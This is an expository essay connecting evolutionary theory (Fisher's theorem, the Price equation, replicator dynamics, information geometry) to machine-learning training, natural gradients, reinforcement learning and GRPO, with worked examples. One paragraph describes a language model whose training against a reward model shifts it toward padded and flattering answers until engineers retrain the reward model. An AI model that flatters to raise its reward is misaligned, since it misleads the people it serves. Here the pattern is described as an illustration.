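Geneticists still disagree about how important the theorem is. Price thought it less important than Fisher had, mainly because the standard of fitness keeps shifting and he wanted a theorem about improvement by a fixed standard. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen defends the partial change as a robust and simple idea that Fisher explained badly. His best argument, in the 2020 paper, is that the critics have no other way of isolating the contribution of selection. He acknowledges that Lessard and Ewens remain unconvinced.

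I think Grafen is right that the partial change is a meaningful quantity, but it's of little use for forecasting. According to Diamant, Engen and Sæther reached a similar conclusion in *Evolutionary and Ecological Processes Determining the Properties of the G Matrix*, finding that the theorem cannot be used to predict how fast a population will respond to a changing environment.

### The same split in training

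In machine learning, the counterpart of the environment is the objective, the rule that gives each setting of the parameters a score. Let U be the objective before a training step and U′ the objective after it. The change in performance is

U′(θ′) − U(θ) = [U(θ′) − U(θ)] + [U′(θ′) − U(θ′)].

The first bracket is the gain on the old objective, and the second is the change in the objective at the new parameters. This is Frank and Slatkin's split in different notation, and it doesn't require a population.

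The network with one parameter moved from 0.75 to 1.25 when its loss was ½(θ − 2)². Its loss fell from about 0.78 to 0.28, a gain of 0.5. If the data then change so that the best value is 2.5 instead of 2, the loss at 1.25 is 0.78 again and the second bracket is −0.5. If the best value keeps rising by 0.5 at every step, the change in the data will cancel the network's gain each time. An engineer watching the loss would see a flat line and might wrongly conclude that the network had stopped learning.

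This is the same steady lag as in Grafen's model. A larger learning rate shortens the network's lag, just as more genetic variance shortens the plants' lag. But if the learning rate is above 2, the network in this example overshoots so far that its loss rises even on the old objective. Selection among clones with fixed scores never overshoots in this way, because its gain is a variance divided by a positive mean.

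### Outside changes and changes the learner causes

The split alone can't show why the objective changed. Either drought or shade could have lowered the plants' scores to (1, 1.5, 3). A gardener could separate the two causes by weeding out the additional tall seedlings on the next plot, so that the frequencies there stay at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If scores there fall only to (1, 1.75, 3.5), drought caused that smaller fall. At the first plot's new frequencies, drought accounts for −0.3125 of the −0.625, and shade from the additional tall seedlings accounts for the other half.

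The equivalent test in training is to freeze the model and see whether the objective still changes. It does for a program that forecasts a shop's sales, because customers' tastes change anyway. In other kinds of training, freezing the model would stop much or all of the change.

Self-play most closely resembles Kokko's two strains. A program that learns a board game by playing against a copy of itself wins half its games both before and after an update, because its opponent improves too. If the new version beats the old one 60% of the time, the gain on the old objective is 0.1 and the effect of changing the objective is −0.1. Engineers can keep old versions as opponents, much as the microbiologists keep frozen ancestors.

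However, a program can keep beating its previous version without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock can learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its previous version each time. Price made the same point about evolution, where steady improvement under each moment's conditions need not produce improvement by a fixed standard.

A reward model causes a different kind of movement. It is a network that learns from human ratings to score a language model's answers, and the language model then trains to raise those scores. Suppose half the answers are plain, a quarter are padded and a quarter are flattering, with scores of 1, 2 and 4. If training shifts these shares as selection shifted the plants', the average score rises from 2 to 2.75. The engineers notice the flattery, collect new ratings and retrain the reward model, which now gives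 scores of 1, 1.5 and 3. The average falls to 2.125. The language model changed the objective only indirectly, by producing answers that led people to revise it.

This example leaves out a problem with units. Offspring can be counted, so a fall from 4 to 3 has a clear meaning. Many reward models have no natural zero, so adding 10 to every score may leave the training unchanged while adding 10 to the second bracket. The old and new reward models need a common scale before anyone can interpret the size of that bracket.

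Some programs that learn by trial and error use a target network, so that the two brackets alternate. Such a program estimates the total future reward from its current position and trains that estimate towards a target, which is the next reward plus a discounted version of its estimate from the next position. To keep the target fixed between updates, engineers calculate it with an old copy of the network, which they update only occasionally.

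A negative environment term does not always mean that learning is going badly. For example, suppose a program receives a reward of 1 at every step and counts each later reward at 0.9 times the one before, so the correct estimate of its total reward is 10. The training target is 1 plus 0.9 times a stored copy of the program's estimate. The estimate and the copy both start at 0, so the first target is 1. Training moves the estimate to 1, which reduces the squared error from 1 to 0. Updating the copy then raises the target to 1.9 and the error to 0.81. In the next round, the estimate reaches 1.9 and the target moves to 2.71. Each update of the copy increases the error, which makes the environment term negative, but without these updates the estimate would stay at 1 instead of approaching 10.

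### What counts as the objective

When a program gathers its own data, the size of the second bracket depends on how the objective is defined. A robot learning to cross a building, for example, reaches new rooms as it improves. If the objective is performance on the most recent batch of data, every new room changes the objective, and the second bracket is large. If the objective is the average reward the robot earns by following its current rule for choosing actions, it already includes the effect of that rule on where the robot goes, so the second bracket is zero as long as the building stays the same.

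Fisher's convention differs from both. Frank compares Fisher's average effects to the slopes in gradient descent, because each slope measures one parameter's effect with the others held fixed. For the one-parameter network, the slope of performance was 1.25 and the step was 0.5, so the counterpart of b·Δp is 0.625. The actual gain was only 0.5, because the slope flattened during the step. Fisher's convention would put the difference of −0.125 in the environment term, although neither the data nor the loss function had changed. An engineer would normally count it as part of the gain on the old objective.

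The algebra is exact in both fields, but "environment" covers more in Fisher's theorem than "objective" usually does in training. Fisher counted interactions among genes as part of the environment. Interactions among a network's parameters normally belong to the objective, and they stay in the first bracket as long as the loss function and the data don't change.

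## Selection as steepest ascent, 1979 to 2026

Fisher's theorem gives the speed at which selection raises mean fitness. In 1958 the geneticist Motoo Kimura added a claim about direction: among all changes in frequency that satisfy a constraint, selection produces the one that raises mean fitness fastest. According to *Riemannian game dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2016), the mathematicians Siavash Shahshahani and Ethan Akin made the claim rigorous in 1979 by turning Kimura's constraint into a measure of distance. Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same measure by another route in the 1990s, although ordinary training does not use it.

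### Why "steepest" depends on distance

The direction of steepest ascent is the one that gains the most height for a step of a given length, so it depends on how one measures length. *Conjugate Natural Selection* (Raab, de Alfaro and Liu, 2022) illustrates this with a journey from Rome to Chicago. The cities have nearly the same latitude, so on a flat grid of latitude and longitude, the quickest way to get closer to Chicago is to go almost due west. But the shortest route over the globe starts north-west.

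Gradient descent has the same problem with units. Suppose performance rises by 3 for every metre added to a parameter, and the learning rate is 1. The ordinary gradient descent rule then moves the parameter by 3 metres. If an engineer records the parameter in centimetres instead, the slope is 0.03 and the rule moves it by 0.03 centimetres, 10,000 times less. Raab and colleagues call the rule dimensionally invalid for this reason, and complain that teachers of machine learning often don't mention it.

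Frequencies have no units, but rare and common types raise a similar question. A type that goes from 50% to 51% of a population has grown by a fiftieth, while one that goes from 0.1% to 1.1% has grown elevenfold. Ordinary distance treats these changes as equal. Shahshahani's metric divides each squared change by the type's frequency, so that a small step has squared length

Σ(Δq)²/q.

By this measure, the rare type's change contributes 500 times as much to the squared length as the common type's.

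### The steepest change in frequency

The replicator equation is the standard model of selection in continuous time:

dq/dt = q(U − Ū).

Here U is a type's growth rate and Ū is the average. If U is instead the number of offspring, selection over a whole generation changes each type's frequency q by q(U − Ū)/Ū, which points in the same direction.

To see that this direction is the steepest, write any change in frequency as Δq = qa, where a is the proportional change in a type's share. The average of a is zero because the shares always add up to one. With the scores U held fixed,

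gain in mean fitness = Σ UΔq = Σ qUa = Cov(U, a),

squared length = Σ(Δq)²/q = Σ qa² = Var(a).

A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, and the correlation can't be more than one. Among steps of the same length, the standard deviations of U and a are fixed, so the gain is largest when the correlation is one. That requires a to be proportional to U − Ū, which makes Δq proportional to q(U − Ū), the replicator change.

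Mertikopoulos and Sandholm reach the same answer by subtracting a cost of movement from the gain. If the cost is half of Σ(Δq)²/q, the best change is the replicator's. If it is half of Σ(Δq)², the best change for each type is its score minus the plain average of the scores, which ignores how common the types are. They also consider costs that penalise changes in rare types more heavily still. For the plants, with frequencies 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and scores 1, 2 and 4, three such costs give three directions:

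| Squared length of a step | Short | Middling | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ(Δq)² | −1.33 | −0.33 | 1.67 |
| Σ(Δq)²/q | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Σ(Δq)²/q² | −0.17 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The share of middling plants falls under the first measure, stays the same under the second and rises under the third. Real selection changed the three shares by −1/4, 0 and +1/4, which is the direction given by the second measure. The squared length of that step is 0.0625/0.5 + 0.0625/0.25 = 0.375. The variance of relative fitness is also 0.375, because a equals w − 1 when selection is the only cause of change.

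Each direction is the steepest only under its own measure of length. The plants' actual step raised the average number of offspring by 0.75. A step in the first direction would raise it by 0.735 if it had the same Shahshahani length, and by 0.764 if it had the same ordinary length. Any change that raises mean fitness is the steepest under some measure of length. We therefore learn little from Kimura's principle unless we have an independent reason to divide by q.

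### Where the metric comes from

One reason is chance. In the Wright–Fisher model, each generation is a random sample from the one before. Sampling moves common types by more percentage points than rare ones, so a change of one point is more surprising in a rare type. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) links Shahshahani's metric to this model. Multiplying Σ(Δq)²/q by the number of individuals gives the chi-squared statistic, which researchers use to test whether counts differ from expectation. For the 16 offspring, the expected counts were 8, 4 and 4 and the actual counts were 4, 4 and 8, so chi-squared is 16/8 + 0 + 16/4 = 6, which is 16 × 0.375.

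Statisticians already had this measure. Fisher information describes how sharply the probability of the data depends on a parameter, and in 1945 the statistician C. R. Rao used it to define distances between probability distributions. For parameters x₁, x₂ and so on, the entries of the Fisher–Rao metric are

g_ij = E[(∂ log p/∂x_i)(∂ log p/∂x_j)].

When the parameters are the frequencies themselves, the Fisher–Rao metric reduces to a diagonal matrix with the entry 1/q for a type of frequency q. Harper (2009), in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory*, uses this to explain Shahshahani's geometry, whose metric is the Fisher–Rao metric for a population divided into types. Akin's version differs from Shahshahani's when total population size can vary, but the two agree on frequencies.

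The Fisher–Rao metric is also the only one, apart from a constant factor, that is unaffected by irrelevant distinctions. Suppose half the tall plants have red flowers and half have white, and colour has no effect on anything. If we count them as two types, each has half the frequency and half the change, so their combined contribution to Σ(Δq)²/q stays the same, but their contribution to Σ(Δq)² is halved. Sorting the plants by colour therefore shifts the ordinary steepest direction, so that the middling plants lose 0.43 times as much as the short ones instead of 0.25 times as much.

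Frank has a simpler explanation of why Fisher information appears in so many fields. If the trait in the Price equation is relative fitness, the selection term is Δq·w, which equals Σ(Δq)²/q. This sum therefore appears whenever shares of a fixed total change, whether or not anyone is estimating a parameter. That explains why it recurs, but the reason it is a good measure of distance comes from the invariance argument.

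Square roots make the geometry easier to picture. If r = √q for each type, the squares of the r values add up to one, so every population is a point on a sphere of radius one. The Fisher–Rao distance is twice the distance along the surface. The plant population moves from about (0.71, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), an arc of 0.294, so the distance is 0.588. The square root of 0.375 is slightly larger, 0.612, because the formula Σ(Δq)²/q approximates the squared distance well only for small steps.

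### Rare types and absent types

Under the replicator equation, a type's rate of change is proportional to its frequency. If short plants have a growth rate of 1 and tall plants 4, the tall plants' share, q, rises at a rate of 3q(1 − q). That rate is 0.75 when tall plants make up half the population but only 0.003 when they make up a thousandth. Steepest ascent using ordinary distance would give a rate of 1.5 in both cases.

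If a type's frequency is zero, its rate of change is also zero, so selection never introduces an absent type. Ordinary steepest ascent would create tall plants in a population that had none, and would push the share of an absent but unfit type below zero unless an extra rule stopped it. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that with such a rule, the population's path changes direction abruptly when a type disappears, and types can disappear and return repeatedly.

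The replicator equation doesn't eliminate types in finite time. With constant growth rates, each type's share is proportional to its starting value times e^(Ut), where U is the type's growth rate. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) derives this solution from the Fisher metric. For growth rates that vary, *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), which applies the equation to AI reasoning, shows that if their absolute values never exceed M, a share after time t is at least e^(−2Mt) times its starting value. A finite population can still lose a type by chance.

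Mutation lets absent types appear, which requires a different geometry. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) describes earlier work on equations close to a standard model of selection with mutation. These equations are also a gradient flow, but under a combined metric that also allows movement between neighbouring types.

### When there is a fixed hill to climb

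So far the scores have been fixed, and so has mean fitness as a function of the frequencies. If the scores depend on the frequencies, the replicator change is still the steepest for the current scores, but the population may not keep climbing any single function. Harper's condition for such a function to exist is that the scores are the partial derivatives of some function V of the frequencies, U_i = ∂V/∂q_i. The population then climbs V as steeply as possible under the Fisher–Rao metric, and V rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores.

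Constant scores meet the condition, with V equal to mean fitness. Symmetric interactions, where type i gains as much from meeting type j as j gains from meeting i, also meet it. In Shahshahani's original case, the types were variants of one gene, and the interactions were symmetric because an individual that carries variants i and j has the same fitness whichever parent supplied which. With symmetric interactions, V is half of mean fitness, so mean fitness rises at twice the variance. Fisher's partial change accounts for half of the rise, and the environment term accounts for the other half, because a variant that becomes more common raises the scores of the variants it does well with.

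In rock–paper–scissors, one player's gain is another's loss, so the mean score is always zero. Suppose half of a population plays rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Rock scores 0 on average, paper 1/4 and scissors −1/4. The replicator equation moves players from scissors to paper at a rate of 1/16. If the scores stayed fixed, this would raise the mean at a rate of 1/32, the variance of the scores. Since the mean stays at zero, the environment term must be −1/32. The population keeps cycling, even though it moves in the direction of steepest ascent for the current scores at every moment.

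*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) extends this to players who each adjust the probabilities of their own actions. In any game, the replicator equation moves each player along the steepest ascent of that player's own payoff. The players all climb one shared function only in potential games, where a single function gives every player's gain from changing action. Harmonic games are the opposite extreme. The incentives to move towards and away from each combination of actions cancel out, and play almost always returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often.

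Every finite game is a sum of a potential game and a harmonic one, so a game can mix steady improvement with cycling. In the paper's simulations, the cycles break down as the potential part grows. The paper's results assume continuous time. With finite steps, the usual learning rule moves away from the balanced mixture of actions in two-player games like rock–paper–scissors, rather than just cycling around it.

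### Amari's natural gradient

The Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari worked on neural networks that produce outputs at random. The weights of such a network determine a probability for each output, so a change in the weights has a Fisher–Rao length. Amari, in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, shows that the steepest way to reduce a loss L by this measure is to move the weights in the direction

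−G⁻¹∇L,

where G is the Fisher information matrix of the network's outputs. He called G⁻¹∇L the natural gradient. The paper cites work on statistics, neural networks and signal processing, but none on population genetics. In the same year as Harper's paper, *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) pointed out that the replicator equation is a natural gradient in Amari's sense.

A network that answers yes with probability p = 0.1 illustrates the advantage of this rule. A yes scores 1 and a no scores 0, so average performance is p. The adjustable parameter could be p itself or, more usually, its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient ascent on p raises it to 0.2, while ordinary gradient ascent on the log-odds raises p only to about 0.101. The natural gradient raises p to about 0.109 in both cases, apart from a small difference that disappears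 as the steps get smaller. The replicator equation gives the same rate, because q(U − Ū) is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which multiplied by the learning rate is a step of 0.009.

Amari also proved that in on-line learning, where a network uses each example only once, natural gradient learning with a learning rate of 1/t at step t eventually becomes as accurate as finding the best fit to all the examples together. A simple case is estimating the mean of a bell curve with known variance σ². If m is the current estimate, the ordinary gradient for a new observation x is (x − m)/σ². Multiplying this by σ², the inverse of the Fisher information, leaves x − m. Adding 1/t of this to m at each step gives the average of the observations so far, which is the same estimate one would get from using them all together.

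*Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (Amari, 1998) suggested that the method might also reduce plateaus, the long stretches of training in which a multilayer network hardly improves. Researchers have since used natural gradients in reinforcement learning to train the rule by which a program chooses actions.

### Selection with fewer numbers than types

The replicator equation tracks the frequency of every type, which is impossible when the types are all the possible settings of a large network. Researchers instead describe the population with a few parameters, such as the mean and spread of a bell curve. Selection may then lead to a distribution that no setting of those parameters can describe. Raab and colleagues prove that natural gradient descent on the parameters matches the replicator equation at each moment as closely as the parameters allow. They measure closeness by the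 mean squared error in the types' proportional rates of change.

Suppose a botanist uses one number, p, to describe a population of short, medium and tall plants, assuming that their shares are (1 − p)², 2p(1 − p) and p². At p = 1/2 the shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The table shows the rates of change when the growth rates are 1, 2 and 4.

| | Short | Middling | Tall | Mean height | Mean fitness |
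|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | −0.3125 | −0.125 | 0.4375 | 0.75 | 1.1875 |
| Natural gradient on p | −0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.125 |

At this point, changing p moves plants only between short and tall, so the natural gradient can't reproduce the loss of middling plants. It still gets the rise in mean height exactly right. Raab and colleagues show that the averages whose changes the approximation gets right are those of traits that vary linearly with the proportional changes in the shares as the parameters vary. Here those proportional changes are −4, 0 and 4 for heights 0, 1 and 2.

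They also tested the method on a standard problem, finding the lowest point of a bowl covered in regular ripples. They updated a bell curve with five parameters, using 40 random samples at each step, and found that this could replace simulating a population directly. But if the family of distributions is badly chosen, the best match within it may still be poor. A single bell curve, for example, can't represent a population splitting between two distant peaks.

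For some populations, selection matches steepest ascent exactly. According to *Natural Gradient Ascent in Evolutionary Games* (2022), when traits follow a bell curve and payoffs are quadratic, the replicator equation is the natural gradient flow of mean fitness. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) also finds that selection moves both the mean and the covariance of traits along natural gradients.

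Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, starts from traits instead of frequencies. The Lande equation, a standard model of trait evolution, multiplies the gradient of log fitness by the covariance matrix of the traits. Vanchurin treats this matrix as the inverse of a metric, so that distances are short in directions where the population varies a lot, and the Lande equation becomes steepest ascent. He derives the relation between the matrix and the metric by finding the highest-entropy distribution with a given average squared distance from the mean. But that constraint already assumes that the metric determines how the population spreads out, which is reasonable as a model of variation but need not hold in real populations.

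Grimmer works in the opposite direction, asking what natural gradient methods need to simulate an evolving asexual population faithfully. He concludes that they need random drift of a specific size. The drift's variance is approximately the variance that mutation adds in each generation minus the change in the variance of the group that the program tracks. If mutation adds 0.04 and the group's variance falls from 1 to 0.99, the drift must have a variance of about 0.05.

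### Ordinary gradient descent

None of this makes ordinary gradient descent a form of selection. Frank classifies it as a method with a constant Euclidean metric, meaning it uses plain squared distance between lists of weights. Weights are not shares of anything, since they can be negative and their total can change. Even if we treat the network's possible outputs as the population, the ordinary step depends on how the engineer chose to write the parameters. In the yes-or-no example, ordinary ascent on the log-odds moved p about an eleventh as far as the replicator equation would have, and that fraction shrinks as p gets smaller.

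Engineers could use the natural gradient instead, but it depends on the Fisher matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights. For a network with a billion weights, that is a billion billion entries. In practice they use approximations or the metrics built into adaptive optimizers, which take less computation.

There is also more than one Fisher matrix. Frank describes Amari's metric as one for a distribution over alternative parameter vectors, but in Amari's networks the distribution is over inputs and outputs. A distribution over parameter vectors is closer to a biological population, and Raab and colleagues used one in their search for the lowest point. Ordinary training has no such distribution, so Frank has to assign probabilities to vectors that the training never visits in order to calculate this Fisher matrix. He acknowledges that the choice is arbitrary.

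## Reinforcement as selection by consequences, 1981 to 2026

When a learner chooses at random among several actions, the probabilities of those actions can serve as frequencies, even if the learner is a single animal or neural network. Psychologists compared this kind of learning to natural selection long before they had an equation for it. B. F. Skinner, an American psychologist who studied how rewards change the behaviour of rats and pigeons, had made the comparison since the 1950s. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), he argued that the same kind of cause explains the evolution of species, the behaviour of individuals and the evolution of cultures. A rat that gets food after pressing a lever presses it more often, much as a gene spreads because of its effects on earlier carriers.

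Psychologists call the food a reinforcer. The law of effect is their name for the tendency of rewarded behaviour to become more frequent. Skinner made his argument in words, without equations. Applying the Price equation to the rat requires defining the items, their fitness and what counts as transmission, and psychologists have done this in at least three ways.

### McDowell's population of behaviours

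In 2004 J. J. McDowell, a psychologist at Emory University, published a computer model in which behaviours reproduce. The model holds 100 potential behaviours, each a string of ten binary digits that encodes a whole number from 0 to 1023. In one example from Emory, the numbers 471 to 511 represent ways of pressing one lever, 512 to 552 represent ways of pressing another, and the rest represent behaviours that do nothing useful.

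At each step, the program performs one behaviour chosen at random from the population. If a reward follows, it breeds the next generation mainly from behaviours whose numbers are close to that of the rewarded behaviour. If no reward follows, it picks the parents at random. Each digit in a child comes from either parent with equal chance, and the program then flips a digit in a few of the children.

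In the Price equation's terms, the items are potential behaviours, fitness is a behaviour's share in producing the next generation, and the transmission term covers differences between parents and children. After an unrewarded behaviour, the selection term is zero on average, although chance still changes the frequencies. How the behaviours are coded also matters, as it did in Altenberg's genetic algorithms. The binary forms of 511 and 512 differ in all ten digits, and flipping a single digit never turns a behaviour that presses one lever into one that presses the other.

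McDowell tested the model against the matching law, which Richard Herrnstein proposed in the 1960s. According to this law, an animal divides its choices among options in the same proportions as the rewards it gets from them. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* reports that the law describes pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and people, but that most studies find undermatching, where the animal chooses the better option less often than the law predicts. A more flexible version of the law is

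B₁/B₂ = b(R₁/R₂)^a,

where B counts responses, R counts rewards, b is a bias towards one option, and an exponent a below 1 means undermatching. If a pigeon gets three quarters of its food from the left key, strict matching predicts 75% of its pecks there. With no bias and an exponent of 0.8, the figure is 71%.

*Undermatching is an emergent property of selection by consequences* (McDowell and Caron, 2007) found that the model also undermatches, although none of its rules refers to matching. *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior* reports that, in the 2004 study, the response rate for a single rewarded behaviour closely followed the curve that matching theory predicts and, under some conditions, resembled data from rats. Emory University's *McDowell's Lab* states that the model conforms to every empirically valid equation of matching theory, with parameters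 similar to those of live animals.

Selection explains only part of this fit. In *Approximating McDowell’s Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics with Stochastic Neural Networks*, Riley (2022) built two neural networks that store the population in their connection weights, but they behaved differently from McDowell's model. He traced important features of the model's behaviour to genetic drift, the random changes in frequency that occur in any finite population. Adding a small reward at every step, regardless of behaviour, imitated drift and brought one network's results closer to the model's. Riley points out that McDowell's model is biologically implausible and cannot generalise across a large range of stimuli.

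### Behaviours or animals as the items

McDowell simulated selection without using the Price equation. William Baum introduced the equation to this field in *Selection by consequences, behavioral evolution, and the price equation* (2017), applying it to response rates, choice and problems of self-control. He called the equation a derived identity, not a theory, but thought it could restate or even replace the law of effect. He treats behaviours in one set of trials as the equation's items and behaviours in a later set as their descendants.

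Borgstede (2024) objects in *Behavioral selection in structured populations* that Baum never fully explains how one behaviour produces another, which makes the fitness of a behaviour hard to interpret. A peck on Tuesday is not the offspring of a particular peck on Monday. One can still match Monday's pecks as a group with Tuesday's and calculate their fitness, w, from pecking's share of behaviour on each day, but w then only describes what the pigeon did.

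*The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement* (Borgstede and Eggert, 2021) applies the Price equation to a population of whole animals and treats survival as the relevant part of fitness. An animal that survives counts as its own offspring, so everything it learns belongs to the equation's transmission term. The paper expands that term by applying the equation again within each animal, as Price did within groups, to compare episodes in that animal's life.

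| | Item | Fitness | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDowell | A potential behaviour | Its share in producing the next generation | Recombination and mutation |
| Baum | A behaviour in one set of trials | Its contribution to a later set | Differences between a behaviour and its later counterparts |
| Borgstede and Eggert | An animal | Its survival, predicted from events such as finding food | Learning, which a second covariance then describes |

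The expansion meets a difficulty at once. Survival belongs to the whole animal, so it can't vary between one morning's foraging and the next. Borgstede and Eggert therefore replace it with something that predicts survival and does vary, such as food. Their covariance-based law of effect is

wΔb = β Cov(p, b) + δ.

Here b is the time an animal spends on a behaviour in each episode, p is the food it gets, and w is its fitness. The slope β measures how much fitness rises with food across the whole population, and δ is everything else that changes the behaviour.

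Suppose a pigeon pecks a key for 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes in four sessions and gets 2, 4, 6 and 8 pellets. The covariance between pecking time and pellets is 25. If the pigeon's fitness is 1 and each pellet adds 0.02 to it, the law predicts that average pecking time will rise by 0.5 minutes, from 25 to 25.5. If the pellets had come regardless of pecking, the covariance would be zero. It would also be zero if the pigeon had pecked for 25 minutes every time, because there would be no variation in pecking time to select from.

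The Price equation does not guarantee this prediction. Replacing survival with food assumes that the animal's learning follows the covariance with food, and δ includes any departure from this. Borgstede and Eggert justify the assumption by arguing that natural selection should favour this kind of learning, because animals that shift their behaviour towards whatever predicts survival tend to survive.

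The law also gives an account of blocking, a standard puzzle in conditioning. After a rat learns that a light precedes food, the experimenter presents the light and a tone together before the food. Later the rat hardly responds to the tone alone. In *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, de Haan and Simon (2024) explain that the tone predicts no food beyond what the light already predicts, so it produces no further selection. They consider this explanation simpler than supposing that the food had less associative strength left to give.

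The derivation of matching is less convincing. Borgstede (2021), in *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?*, considers an animal that divides its time between two patches where food reappears at intervals. Its behaviour stops changing when the covariance between behaviour and food is zero, which happens at the division that yields the most food. In this situation, that is also the matching division. But *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* notes that animals often match even when matching does not maximise reward, and Borgstede's argument can't explain those cases.

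### The policy gradient as a covariance

Machine-learning researchers have a covariance of their own. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability, p. Let R be an action's reward and x any parameter that affects the probabilities. The slope of the expected reward is

∂(Σ pR)/∂x = Σ R(∂p/∂x) = Σ pRs = E(Rs), where s = ∂ log p/∂x.

Statisticians call s the score, which is unrelated to a score in the sense of a reward. Its average is Σ ∂p/∂x, the slope of a sum that always equals one, so E(s) = 0. We can therefore subtract E(R)E(s) without changing anything, which gives

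∂E(R)/∂x = Cov(R, s).

The computer scientist Ronald Williams based a family of learning rules on this identity in 1992. It is useful because a program can estimate the right-hand side by trying actions and recording the rewards, without knowing what causes the rewards. Because s averages zero, the program can also subtract a constant from every reward to reduce the noise without changing the average step.

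Under Gardner's criterion, a covariance describes selection only if one of its quantities is relative fitness. Dividing positive rewards by their mean, R̄, gives a relative fitness, w, and the gradient becomes R̄ Cov(w, s). The covariance is the change in the average of s that would occur if actions reproduced in proportion to their rewards. This reproduction is hypothetical, and the learner's actual action probabilities may change differently.

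The difference shows in an example with the plants' numbers, where three actions have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and rewards of 1, 2 and 4. A softmax policy stores one number, a logit, for each action and makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The mean reward R̄ is 2, so the covariance formula p(R − R̄) gives slopes of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for the three logits.

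These are the rates of change in the replicator equation, but ordinary gradient ascent adds them to the logits instead of the probabilities. If a logit changes at rate v, its action's probability changes at rate p(v − v̄), where v̄ is the average of v over the policy, here −0.125. The natural policy gradient, which measures steps by the Fisher–Rao metric, changes each logit at rate R − R̄. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) gives both rules in this form.

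| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Change in logit, ordinary gradient | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change in probability, ordinary gradient | −0.1875 | 0.03125 | 0.15625 |
| Change in logit, natural gradient | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Change in probability, natural gradient | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The middle action earns the average reward, so selection leaves its share unchanged. The ordinary gradient increases its share, because the worst action has half the probability and lowering that action's logit raises the probability of both others. The ordinary gradient also raises the probability of rare successes more slowly than selection would, as it did in the yes-or-no network.

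### A single learner and the replicator equation

Some learning rules follow the replicator equation without anyone calculating a metric. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, credit the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, among others, with extending the equation from inheritance to trial-and-error learning. In the rule Börgers and Sarin analysed in 1997, the learner moves the probability of the action it has just taken towards one, by a fraction equal to the reward, and reduces the other probabilities so that they all still sum to one.

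Dividing the three rewards by ten keeps the fractions below one. If the learner takes the best action, its probability goes 40% of the way from 0.25 to 1, reaching 0.55, and the other two fall to 0.3 and 0.15. Taking the worst action raises that action's probability too, from 0.5 to 0.55. Averaged over the actions the learner might take, the new probabilities are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. The changes are −0.05, 0 and 0.05, a tenth of the replicator rates.

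Every reward here strengthens the action that earned it. The worst action becomes less likely only because the others gain more when they are taken. This holds on average and for small steps, but with large steps a learner can take the worst action several times in a row and get stuck on it.

### Comparing answers within a group

Companies and universities now use policy gradients to train language models on problems with checkable answers. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The program samples a group of answers to one question, rewards each answer, and calculates its advantage,

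(reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Answers with positive advantages become more likely. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Relative fitness minus one also subtracts the mean reward from each reward, but it divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation, giving 3 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore changes the strength of selection from question to question. Adding a constant to every reward changes relative fitness but not the advantages, because it shifts the mean and leaves the standard deviation the same.

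Training of this kind often makes a model more accurate on a single attempt while reducing the variety of its answers. Researchers measure single-attempt accuracy with pass@1, the chance that one answer is correct, and variety partly with pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied a method that rewards whichever answer is most common in the group, without using an answer key. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 67.4% to 79.3% but lowered its pass@16 from 89.6% to 83.2%. After training on a smaller set of competition problems, the model scored 16.7% on both measures because it solved the same few problems on nearly every attempt.

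Fitness in this method depends on frequency, so an early lead grows even when the leading answer is wrong. To counter this, Zhou and colleagues gave extra reward to unusual reasoning, while still ranking every majority answer above every minority one. The 4-billion-parameter model then reached 79.8% on pass@1 and 93.8% on pass@16. A model twice the size also gained on pass@16 but lost a point on pass@1.

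Variety can also fall when the rewards come from a reliable answer key. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*: a correct solution gains probability in proportion to its starting probability, and common solutions are more likely to be sampled and so to earn a reward at all.

The second reason matters more. Suppose a model produces correct solution A with probability 0.4, correct solution B with probability 0.04, and wrong solutions otherwise. If training doubles both correct probabilities, B becomes easier to find. A gains ten times as much probability as B, but the ratio between them stays at ten to one, because selection among equally fit types preserves their ratio. However, a sample of 16 solutions will miss B about half the time. If training then treats B as wrong while strengthening A as much as before,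 B's probability falls to about 0.009.

The ordinary softmax gradient also adds a bias. In this example, even with exact rewards and a separate logit for each solution, A's probability initially grows by about 27% per unit of time and B's by only 7%.

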